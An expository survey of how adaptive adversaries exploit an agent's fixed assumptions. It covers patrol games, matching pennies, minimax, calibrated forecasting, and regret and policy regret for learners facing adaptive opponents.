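# How adaptive adversaries exploit an agent's fixed assumptions about its environment

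## How an adversary uses a fixed assumption

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes how an agent behaves and chooses its next move accordingly. The agent can be anything that chooses actions based on a picture of its surroundings, such as a person, an organisation, a program or an AI system. A fixed assumption is a belief built into how the agent represents or predicts its environment, which the agent does not revise while it acts. For example, a spam filter may score today's mail by the words that marked last year's spam, and a night guard may watch the wall and never think of the drains. Most fixed assumptions are wrong somewhere, but the error can be harmless for years if no one is looking for it. An adaptive adversary does look for it, and game theory, computer security, machine learning and military planning each have a literature on what happens then.

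### Indifferent surroundings and hostile ones

An environment is indifferent when its behaviour does not depend on the agent's strategy. Weather is the usual example. Security engineers call the other case "Satan's computer", after Anderson and Needham's paper *Programming Satan's Computer*. *Programming Satan's Computer* discusses cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of two to five messages that identify users and authenticate transactions. People kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though programs that short ought to be easy to get right. Anderson and Needham attributed this to an opponent who can alter messages at will, and so can produce the wrong answer at the worst moment. In his foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasted Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", where a program has to survive only random errors and mistakes.

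A rule's error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to its error rate under attack. Suppose a rule errs in one case out of a million. If cases arrive at random, the rule's owner may never notice. But if an opponent can find the bad case and bring it about, the owner loses every time.

It can be hard to tell a hostile environment from an unlucky one. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the other side is hostile by definition, but most situations are not like that. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) proposed classifying an environment by how it reacts to the agent's private strategy, which doesn't require knowing what the other side wants. The environment is hostile if its reaction lowers the agent's payoff, friendly if its reaction raises the payoff, and indifferent if it doesn't react.

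Their illustration uses four gambling machines with two levers each. In every round exactly one lever pays, and the machine selects it before the agent pulls. The agent could flip a fair coin 1,000 times to choose its levers, or pull the first lever 500 times and then the second 500 times. Both strategies pull each lever about equally often, so they earn the same on average against a machine that doesn't react to the agent's strategy. By default, all four machines put the reward behind the first lever 40% of the time, but they shift from this default according to a number β. The chance of placing the reward at *z* is proportional to Q(*z*)·exp(β·U(*z*)), where Q is the default distribution and U(*z*) is what the agent's strategy would earn on average with the reward at *z*. A positive β favors the agent, a negative β works against it, and a larger magnitude makes the reaction stronger.

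Coin-flipping earns a reward in half the rounds on all four machines. For the fixed order, the formula gives an average of 0.50 on the indifferent machine (β = 0), about 0.72 on the friendly one (β = 1), 0.28 on the hostile one (β = −1) and 0.13 on the very hostile one (β = −2). Predictability therefore lowers the reward only on the two hostile machines. It raises the reward on the friendly machine, and an agent that assumes every machine is hostile gives up that gain.

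Ortega and Legg also offer a test for whether the environment is indifferent. If it is, then across the rounds in which the agent pulled the first lever, the reward's position doesn't depend on whether the agent chose that lever by flipping a coin or by following a fixed plan. If the strategy still helps to predict the response once the action is known, the environment has information about the strategy, which they call spying. An agent that has used only one strategy can't apply the test, because it has nothing to compare. The model also covers only a single round, so to learn the environment's attitude from past rounds, the agent must make a further assumption, such as that the attitude stays the same. A patient opponent can exploit that assumption by behaving indifferently until the stakes are high enough.

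### Three sorts of fixed assumption

A statistical assumption holds that the future will resemble the past. Lin (2019) points out in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* that early mathematical work on police patrols treated the frequency of crime at each place as known and independent of the patrols. That is reasonable when allocating cars to deal with traffic accidents. But burglars can learn a patrol pattern and adapt to it, so crime figures from before a new schedule no longer predict where burglaries will happen under it.

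A behavioural assumption holds that the other side acts in some known way. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the choices with a predator that repeatedly meets the same prey. The prey might or might not try to minimise the predator's reward. It might keep to one strategy, drift slowly or switch abruptly, and it might model the predator in return. Designers of learning programs make different assumptions about such behaviour, often without stating them. The survey sorts their programs into five groups of rising sophistication: those that ignore changes in the other agent, forget old data, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or expect the opponent to reason about them. Each step up replaces a crude assumption with a subtler one. Forgetting old data, for example, helps only if the opponent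 changes more slowly than the program forgets.

A representational assumption holds that the agent's list of moves and features is complete. Lin's patrol model has one intruder at one point on a perimeter, and he names an accomplice who observes or disrupts the patrols at another point as a matter for future work. This sort is the hardest to correct from experience. A wrong forecast shows up as a surprise in the agent's own records, whereas a move that the agent never listed may have no column in the records at all. (That is unawareness, which differs from giving a possibility a low probability.)

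### The adversary's steps

In the 1970s, New York City put a uniformed policeman on every subway train. For at least the first few months, he walked back and forth between car 1 and car 10, so a mugger could easily have avoided him. Steve Alpern remembered these patrols decades later, and they prompted the model in *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern and Katsikas, 2019).

The mugger sits in an end car and notes when the policeman comes and goes. From this he infers that the policeman walks steadily to the far end and back. He therefore strikes as soon as the policeman leaves his car, because the policeman will not return for 18 moves and any robbery that takes up to 17 is safe. If the policeman starts turning at random, the mugger does better to wait until the policeman has been away for longer, because a robbery lasting two periods fails half the time if it begins at once. Alpern and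 Katsikas prove what such a mugger could do, but they do not report a real case.

Some adversaries don't need to watch, because they have the rule in writing or can buy a copy of the product. For those who do, the best time to attack depends on what they can see. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022) models an attacker who sees far more than the mugger. This attacker knows the defender's whole history of moves and may even learn the next destination as the defender sets off, which makes the moment of departure the best time to attack. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019) studied a version of the subway problem where the patroller works from a base and the attacker sees only whether she is present at one site. They found that the attacker should wait until the second period of her absence, because in the first she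 is certainly back at base and could return at once, while by the second she has probably gone somewhere else.

### What the adversary gets to see

The main distinction computer scientists draw is between oblivious and adaptive adversaries. The definitions come from *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994), which studies programs that must answer each request without knowing what comes next. An oblivious adversary knows the program's full description but must write out every request before the program makes its first move. An adaptive adversary picks each request after seeing the program's answers to the earlier ones. Albers, in *Online algorithms*, reduces the difference to whether the adversary may see the outcomes of the program's earlier random choices.

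If the agent's program makes no random choices, an oblivious adversary can predict every answer from the program's description, without watching the agent. Watching gives an adaptive adversary no further information, so the two are equally strong. By Ortega and Legg's criterion, even an oblivious adversary is hostile if it has read the agent's rule and planned against it.

Between the two are adversaries with different amounts of memory. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) models every adversary as a sequence of loss functions, one for each round, chosen in advance. An oblivious adversary's loss functions depend only on the agent's current action, a memory-bounded adversary's also depend on the last *m* actions, and an unrestricted adaptive adversary's depend on the whole history. An adversary can therefore adapt by following a long enough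 lookup table. It also doesn't have to be malicious, since a penalty for switching actions counts as an adversary with a memory of one step. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a stronger adversary, which responds to the agent's *m* most recent policies (its rules for choosing actions) and not just to the actions it took. Once the agent has kept the same policy for *m* rounds, the adversary's response to that policy stays fixed.

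### A guard and an intruder

Suppose a guard passes a door once an hour on average. An intruder needs 20 minutes at the door and fails if the guard passes during that time. The intruder knows the rule the guard follows and can see the guard.

If the guard passes every hour on the hour, the intruder starts just after a pass and always succeeds. He can time this with a clock, without seeing the guard.

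Suppose the guard instead passes once in each hour, at a random minute. A blind attempt that falls within one hour succeeds with probability 2/3, because the pass is equally likely to come at any of the 60 minutes and 40 of them fall outside the attempt. (A blind attempt that straddles two hours, with ten minutes in each, does slightly better, at 5/6 × 5/6, or 69%.) But an intruder who watches can exploit the fixed quota of one pass an hour by waiting for an hour in which the guard passes in the first 40 minutes. At least 20 minutes then remain with no further pass, so the intruder always succeeds again. On average, two hours in three are like this, so he has a 96% chance of getting one within three hours.

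The guard can remove the quota by making the passes memoryless, which means that a pass is equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. If passes average one an hour, the chance of going 20 minutes without one is e^(−1/3), about 72%, however long the intruder has watched.

This stops the leak, but the guard can do better. Memoryless passes sometimes bunch, and about 4% of 20-minute stretches contain two or more. Catching an intruder twice is no better than catching him once, so the extra passes are wasted. Lin solved the general problem, and for these numbers his solution is to set a mark every 20 minutes and pass at each one with probability 1/3. Any 20-minute attempt then includes exactly one mark, and the intruder succeeds with probability 2/3 whether he watches or not.

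| Guard's rule | Intruder who cannot see the guard | Intruder who watches |
|---|---|---|
| On every hour | 100% | 100% |
| Once in each hour, at a random minute | 67% (69% across the hour) | 100% |
| Memoryless, one an hour on average | 72% | 72% |
| At each 20-minute mark with probability 1/3 | 67% | 67% |

Lin's rule is optimal against an intruder who needs 20 minutes, but it is also the rule that depends most on the model's list of possible moves. An intruder who needs only 19 minutes can start just after a mark, finish before the next, and always succeed. Against the memoryless guard, the same improvement raises his chance of success only from 72% to 73%. Lin advises setting the marks by the shortest possible attack, which is sound if someone knows how long that attack takes.

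If the number of passes is fixed, an intruder can again learn a little from the ones he sees. Say the guard has exactly twelve passes for a twelve-hour shift and scatters them over the 36 marks. An intruder who can hide for two hours, and who happens to see passes at the first five marks, knows that seven passes remain for 31 marks. His chance rises to 77%, the highest that Lin's bound allows.

Being visible can make even a well-designed patrol less effective. Lin's guards all follow the same route and only their timing varies, but the patroller that Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas studied has to travel between her base and many sites, with no memory of where she has been. An attacker who sees her at one site therefore learns something about where she can be next. For short attacks and many sites, wearing a uniform cuts the share of attacks she intercepts by a factor of four. In both models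 the attacker always attacks, so neither accounts for deterrence, the most likely reason for uniforms.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs and formal models, like the guard's, establish what must follow if the players, moves and payoffs are as listed, but not whether a real contest fits that list. Controlled experiments can show that a particular opponent beats a particular agent, and by how much, but when no attack succeeds, the defence may be sound or the attacker may be weak. Observation of systems in use shows what attackers choose to do when they must spend money and effort on real targets, but it misses attacks that nobody noticed and seldom has a comparison group. Case reports from war games and war are the main source on open conflict, where the sides can invent moves or change the rules, unlike in a formal game. A good case report proves that something can happen but not how likely it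 is, because people write up the striking cases and forget the plans that worked as expected.

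## Proofs about predictable players

The guard who passes at random doesn't have to assume anything about the intruder's habits. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a strategy that needs no assumptions about the opponent's habits exists in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses.

### The minimax theorem

A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. Write x for the agent's mixed strategy, y for the opponent's, and U(x, y) for the agent's average payoff. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is:

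max_x min_y U(x, y) = min_y max_x U(x, y) = v

On the left, the agent commits to a strategy and the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for the agent. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, the agent does no worse by going first, so it can publish its probabilities and still get v, the value of the game. A strategy that secures v is an equilibrium strategy. If both players use one, neither can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

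Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, states the theorem this way. If the agent has a reply worth at least v to each of the opponent's strategies, then it has a single strategy worth at least v against all of them. This looks like a mistake, like concluding that one key opens every lock because every lock has a key. The inference works here only because both players can randomize among a finite number of moves. It fails in a game with infinitely many moves where two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, since every number has a reply that beats it but no strategy is safe.

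A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against a best response to it:

exploitability(x) = v − min_y U(x, y)

It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other.

### Matching pennies

An agent and an opponent each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the opponent wins 1 from the agent, and if they differ, the agent wins 1. The value of this game is 0.

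If the agent shows heads at random 60% of the time, the opponent's best response is to always show heads. The opponent then wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so the agent loses an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. In general, an agent that shows heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|. This is zero at p = 50%, where no opponent can do better than break even on average.

If the agent follows a deterministic rule that the opponent can compute, the opponent copies the agent's next coin and the agent loses 1 each round. An agent that alternates heads and tails has the right overall frequency, half heads, but still loses every round. A rule may be too complicated for a particular opponent to compute, but an agent that relies on this is making an assumption about that opponent.

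Fictitious play, which George W. Brown introduced in 1951, is a deterministic rule that looks adaptive. The agent assumes that its opponent is stationary, meaning that it draws every move from fixed probabilities. The agent counts how often the opponent has played each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game do this, the frequencies of their moves converge to an equilibrium.

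An opponent who knows the rule can win every round. Suppose the agent shows heads whenever its counts are tied. The opponent shows heads too and wins. The agent has now seen one more head than tails, so it expects heads again and shows tails to differ. The opponent also shows tails and wins, which ties the counts and restarts the cycle. After 1,000 rounds the agent has recorded heads half the time, as it would expect to against an equilibrium player, but has lost every round. Tossing a fair coin to break ties only halves the expected net loss, because the agent is still predictable in every second round.

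Here the agent revises its forecast after every round, but it always assumes that the opponent's moves don't depend on the agent's.

### Forecasters and rainmakers

The same problem arises in forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts 30%, on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts 70%, and so on. Hart measures her error over T days as

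K = Σ (n(d)/T) · |a(d) − d|

where the sum runs over the forecasts d that she used, n(d) is the number of days on which she used d, and a(d) is the share of those days on which it rained.

Suppose her forecasts follow a deterministic rule that a rainmaker can compute. He makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, so K is at least 0.5. Always forecasting 50% doesn't help, because then it never rains. The construction comes from Oakes, and Dawid gave a different proof of the same impossibility in the same 1985 volume (V'yugin, 2008, *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*).

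In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the rainmaker does, if she randomises. Each day she draws her forecast from a distribution that depends on the past. The rainmaker may know the distribution, but he must choose the weather before he sees the draw. Hart recalls that journals kept rejecting the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that publication came seven years after the technical report.

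Hart's own proof uses the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could announce each morning's chance of rain, rounded to a point on a grid, so she has a good reply to each of his strategies. The grid and a fixed number of days make the game finite, so by the theorem she has a single mixed strategy that is good against every rainmaker. With N points on the grid, N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N. An error of 10 percentage points takes 1,000 days, and an error of one percentage point takes a million.

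This is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call it "backcasting", because the forecaster predicts nothing. She picks forecasts whose errors tend to offset her earlier ones, so her record can essentially only improve. If wet and dry days alternate, a constant 50% forecast of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

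Coarse forecasts also leave some permanent error. V'yugin proved that if the possible forecasts are always at least Δ apart, some sequence of weather keeps producing an average error of at least Δ/4, even if the forecaster randomises. For forecasts 10 percentage points apart, that is an error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody knows the fastest rate at which the error can shrink. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total error over T days, rather than the average, grows as T^(2/3). In 2025, Dagan and colleagues proved a bound with a smaller exponent but didn't specify how much smaller. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound by about 5% over a million days. The best lower bound listed in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε))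 Error Bound* (2026) has an exponent of 0.54389, so it may be possible to reduce the upper bound much further.

### Why the draw has to stay hidden

In this literature the opponent usually sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) put it in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. If the opponent sees the randomisation too, it no longer protects her. A rainmaker who hears today's forecast before he decides the weather can apply Oakes's rule to it. An opponent who sees the agent's coin in advance wins every round of matching pennies. So does an opponent who has the seed of the agent's random number generator, because the program is deterministic to anyone with the seed.

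Foster and Hart avoid this problem by changing how calibration is scored. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 69.9% separately from days with a forecast of 70%. If the score blends neighbouring forecasts smoothly, a deterministic forecaster can meet the standard against any rainmaker, without making a random draw that could leak. They argue that the weaker standard loses little if the people using the forecasts would act in much the same way at 69.9% and at 70%.

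In matching pennies, an opponent who sees an agent's random draws only afterwards gains nothing from them, because each toss is independent of the last. But in many problems, an agent's earlier draws determine its current state. This is true of the request-answering programs that Ben-David and colleagues studied. They compare a program's cost with the lowest possible cost for the whole sequence of requests, and call the ratio between the two the competitive ratio.

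One example is a computer's cache, which has room for K pages of memory. When the cache is full, the program must choose which page to discard to make room for a new one. No deterministic program can guarantee a ratio below K. Against an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the requests in advance, a randomised program can reduce the ratio to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For K = 100, that is about 5.2 instead of 100.

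An adaptive offline adversary, as Ben-David and colleagues call it, works out its own best answers only at the end, with hindsight. They proved that if a randomised program achieves some ratio against every such adversary, then a deterministic program achieves the same ratio, so randomising can't improve the guarantee against these adversaries.

The proof treats the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. Suppose the requester had a plan that pushed the ratio over the limit against every deterministic program. A randomised program chooses at random among deterministic ones, so the plan would beat it too, which contradicts the assumption that some randomised program stays within the limit. The requester therefore has no such plan, so after any request, at least one answer keeps the answerer out of a lost position. A deterministic program can stay within the limit by always giving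 such an answer.

The paper defines this theorem's adversary as seeing only the answers already given, not the coin tosses to come, though summaries often describe it as knowing the random bits. An adversary who also knew the future tosses would be at least as strong, so randomising can't help against that one either.

An agent can therefore safely reveal a random draw once it no longer affects anything, but not while it still determines the agent's position. The uniformed patroller revealed a draw that still determined her position whenever an attacker saw her at a site.

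### What an equilibrium strategy doesn't give

In matching pennies, a player who chooses each move by flipping a fair coin wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always shows heads, from whom a best response would win 1 per round. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that in a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy that uses every available move never wins anything on average, and one that leaves some moves out may also win nothing.

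The guarantee also fails with three players. Suppose three people each show a coin, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, no one can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still tossing a fair coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. This can happen through shared habit, without any conspiracy. If the two secretly share one coin toss each round, the third player loses 1 a round on average whatever he does.

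When players share interests, the difficulty is choosing among equilibria. Suppose two friends want to meet at either the station or the café. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the café, but if each friend follows a different one, they won't meet. Players in a two-player zero-sum game don't have this problem, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

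The most serious gap is that the model can leave out moves. An equilibrium strategy needs no statistical or behavioural assumptions about the opponent, but it keeps the representational assumption that U(x, y) covers every move the opponent can make. In matching pennies, the listed moves don't include glimpsing the other player's coin and copying it. A player who tosses a fair coin loses 1 per round to an opponent who does this. Solving the game more accurately doesn't help, because the solution still accounts only for the listed moves.

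### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

To win more from a weak opponent than equilibrium play would, an agent has to leave equilibrium, which makes it exploitable. In matching pennies, against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, an agent who always shows tails gains an average of 0.2 a round but risks losing 1 a round if the opponent adapts. Showing tails 60% of the time gains 0.04 and risks 0.2. The possible loss is five times the gain however small the agent's deviation from equilibrium.

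Larger games can offer a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable, and restricted Nash responses, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, are a way to find it. The agent models the opponent and then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play freely otherwise. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. (In the matching pennies example, the agent uses the fair coin when p is below 5/6 and always plays tails when p is above it, because no other way of exploiting this opponent gives the same gain with less exploitability.) Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed such responses for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. Against an opponent who called far too often, the response at p = 0.5 achieved 46%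 of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation (2015) limits the risk differently, by letting the agent risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Only mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy count. Matching pennies has no such mistakes, so under this rule the agent always plays heads and tails with equal probability.

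Müller and colleagues found that an agent can exploit a predictable opponent while risking very little. Their program begins by playing the equilibrium strategy almost all the time and gives a small weight to a learning program. Whenever it estimates that equilibrium play is missing out on enough winnings, it doubles the weight and restarts the learner. If the equilibrium strategy plays every move with some probability, the program's total expected shortfall compared with equilibrium play is at most the largest swing a single round can produce, however long the match lasts and whatever the opponent does. Against an oblivious opponent with a lasting weakness, the winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof doesn't guarantee this against an adaptive opponent, who can stop making the mistake once the program starts to profit from it.

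In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) instead trained a neural network to recognise and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em. Over twelve test opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did. Most of that gain came from one reckless opponent, without which the average falls to 0.04. The network did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve, including the three closest to equilibrium. Caen and colleagues describe it as maintaining near-equilibrium safety, and against an equilibrium player it did only 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play. But an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone, so this result is little evidence of how much a best-responding opponent would win from the network.

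Li and Huang check exploitability directly. Their agent plays an equilibrium strategy until the opponent's frequencies differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. It then builds a cautious model from the confirmed differences and solves for a restricted response. Before playing the result, it computes the best response to that complete strategy, and discards the strategy if the exploitability exceeds a set budget. A wrong model can therefore cost the agent some winnings, but it can't push the expected loss past the budget, even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy. They tested several methods on 24 scripted opponents over 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand:

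| Agent's strategy | Average gain per hand, last fifth of the match | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | about 0 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 0.150 |

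Alternating at random between equilibrium and a best response earns about as much as the checked method, but with almost 14 times the exposure. The fixed restricted response nearly matches the checked method on both earnings and exposure, so in this test the check added more assurance than earnings. But the choice of p = 0.5 was lucky, since in a smaller test with six of the opponents, p = 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

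The check matters most against an opponent that sets a trap. One of Li and Huang's adaptive opponents played badly until the agent adjusted, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

The method has two practical limits. Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game, so the game must be small enough to solve. The agent also needs a lot of data before it can depart from equilibrium play. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly at many decisions instead of making one obvious blunder. The agent found enough evidence to act against only one of these twelve within 800 hands, and against seven within 5,000. If it meets an opponent only a few times, it plays the equilibrium throughout.

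## Proofs about players who learn

Some learning rules do much better than fictitious play. In two-player zero-sum games, they keep the opponent's average winnings close to the value of the game without solving the game first. But the usual measure of a learner's success doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to other moves. Outside zero-sum games, an opponent who knows the learning rule can sometimes steer the learner into choices that benefit the opponent.

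### Regret

Suppose a learner chooses an action in each of T rounds, and action x would cost it f_t(x) in round t, a loss between 0 and 1. If it takes the actions X_1, …, X_T, its regret is

regret = Σ f_t(X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y)

A learner's regret is its actual loss minus the loss it would have had by playing the best single action in every round. If the learner randomises, its regret uses expected losses. A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the opponent does, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

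Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm. In the 1,000 rounds of matching pennies that it lost, always showing heads would have broken even, so its regret was 1,000. EXP3, a popular no-regret algorithm, is a bandit algorithm, which means that its only feedback is the loss of the action it took. Arora and colleagues cite a bound on its regret of √(7Tk ln k) over T rounds with k actions. For two actions and a million rounds, that is at most about 3,100, or 0.003 a round.

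In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) use the minimax theorem to prove that low regret is almost as good as knowing an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. However often the opponent plays each of its moves over T rounds, the learner could have held it to the value of the game per round by repeating a single reply. A no-regret learner does nearly as well as that reply, so the opponent's total winnings exceed T times the value by at most the learner's regret.

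An opponent who knows the algorithm can still collect some of that regret. Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where the step size η sets how fast it reacts. Against Hedge in matching pennies, the opponent can alternate heads and tails. After each head, Hedge is more likely to choose tails, which would have won, and the opponent then shows tails. This makes the two totals equal again, so Hedge chooses heads or tails with equal probability in the next round. On average the opponent gains tanh(η)/2 a round, or about 50 units over 10,000 rounds at η = 0.01 and about 500 at η = 0.1.

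A smaller η reduces this loss but makes Hedge slower to abandon bad actions. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) calculates what an opponent gains from this delay just by repeating an equilibrium strategy. If only one of Hedge's ten actions is a best response to that strategy, the gain is about ln(10)/η, or 230 units at η = 0.01 and 23 at η = 0.1. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives opponent strategies that force a family of algorithms to incur regret of at least C₁/η or C₂ηT, whichever is larger, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. When both constants are positive, even the best choice of η, around 1/√T, leaves the opponent a total gain of order √T, though the gain per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer.

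### How the opponent would have reacted

The regret formula charges every alternative action with the losses that the opponent really set. If the opponent is oblivious, this is a fair comparison. If the opponent adapts, the loss in round t depends on all the learner's actions so far, and the formula becomes

regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_(t−1), y)

The comparison now assumes that the learner could have played y in every round while the opponent kept reacting to X, which no learner could bring about.

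In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner can have zero regret and still earn about a third of what it could have. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner who always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 1,004. Its regret is zero because defecting was the better reply to each move the opponent made. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned 3,000.

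Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which recomputes the opponent's reactions for each alternative:

policy regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The constant defector's policy regret is 1,996 (using payoffs in place of losses). Against an oblivious opponent, the two measures are equal.

They also point out that a learner can lower its ordinary regret just by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", without learning anything useful. Suppose the opponent responds to one action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats that action forever has almost no regret, because every alternative would have had the same loss.

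### Opponents who never forget

No bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, Arora and colleagues let the adversary pick an action y that the learner has a nonzero chance of taking in the first round. Every action has a loss of 0 in that round. From the second round on, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner opened with y and 0 if it didn't.

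The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), and with two actions the adversary can always choose y so that p is at least 1/2. A learner that always played the other action would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round. The learner can discover the punishment only by incurring it, which is too late to avoid it.

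This adversary is strange because it permanently punishes the learner for an arbitrary opening move, even if it gains nothing by doing so. The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every possible reaction, but a learner may still do well against most opponents with long memories.

A second construction is closer to exploitation. The adversary runs its own copy of EXP3 on the learner's observations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that the copy gives it. This pushes a learner that uses EXP3 towards choosing uniformly at random, so with two actions it loses about half a unit a round. If the learner instead stuck to either action, its losses would fall towards zero, because the copy would give that action less and less probability.

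### Playing in batches

If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, a simple change to the learner restores a guarantee. The learner repeats the same action for a batch of τ rounds and passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch were a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so for the rest of the batch the learner sees roughly what it would have seen if it had always played that action.

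If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, and τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the distortion from the previous action, which is the term Tm/τ, but leave the algorithm with fewer lessons. With the best batch length, a regret of order T^q becomes a policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)):

| Learner's problem | Ordinary regret | Policy regret with batches |
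|---|---|---|
| Choose one of k actions | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| Choose a point, losses linear | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
| Choose a point, losses convex | T^(3/4) | T^(4/5) |
| Choose a subset, losses submodular (diminishing increments) | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |

With two actions and a million rounds, EXP3 would use batches of about 47 rounds. Its policy regret would then be at most about 0.04 per round against an adversary with a memory of one round, and 0.23 per round against one with a memory of ten. The learner doesn't have to know how long the adversary's memory is, but the bound doesn't apply to an adversary who remembers 47 rounds or more. Batches get longer as the total number of rounds grows, so they eventually exceed any fixed memory.

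In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any method could improve on the exponent 2/3. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that none can for bandits in general. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) cites this result and extends the theory to games with changing positions.

In such a Markov game, each episode has several steps, and the players' moves determine the next position as well as the payoff. The learner chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every position and step, and the opponent reacts to the learner's policies. Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to make learning practical. If the opponent can change how it reacts from one episode to the next, the number of episodes the learner needs can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the opponent is oblivious. If the opponent's reactions follow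 a fixed but arbitrary rule, the learner may have to try essentially every policy. With two actions, ten positions and five steps, there are 2^50 policies, about a million billion.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora reduce policy regret to order √T by adding a condition they call consistency. If two of the learner's policies agree at some position and step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. This is a strong assumption, because an opponent who plays a best response to the learner's whole policy will generally violate it. Such an opponent's best move now depends on what the learner will do later.

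### Leading a learner on

The value of a game measures what an opponent should be able to earn only when the game is zero-sum. For other games, researchers use the Stackelberg value, V, which is the most the opponent can earn per round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy, assuming the learner plays a best response and breaks ties in the opponent's favor. In a zero-sum game, V equals the ordinary value.

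Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent who knows the payoffs can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent repeats the same commitment, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses any other reply must then shrink to zero. The learner is responding correctly to a fixed strategy, so this isn't much of an exploit.

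The opponent can earn more than V if the learner is mean-based, meaning it rarely takes an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, for some small γ that shrinks as T grows, the learner chooses an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γT. Hedge and common variants of EXP3 are mean-based.

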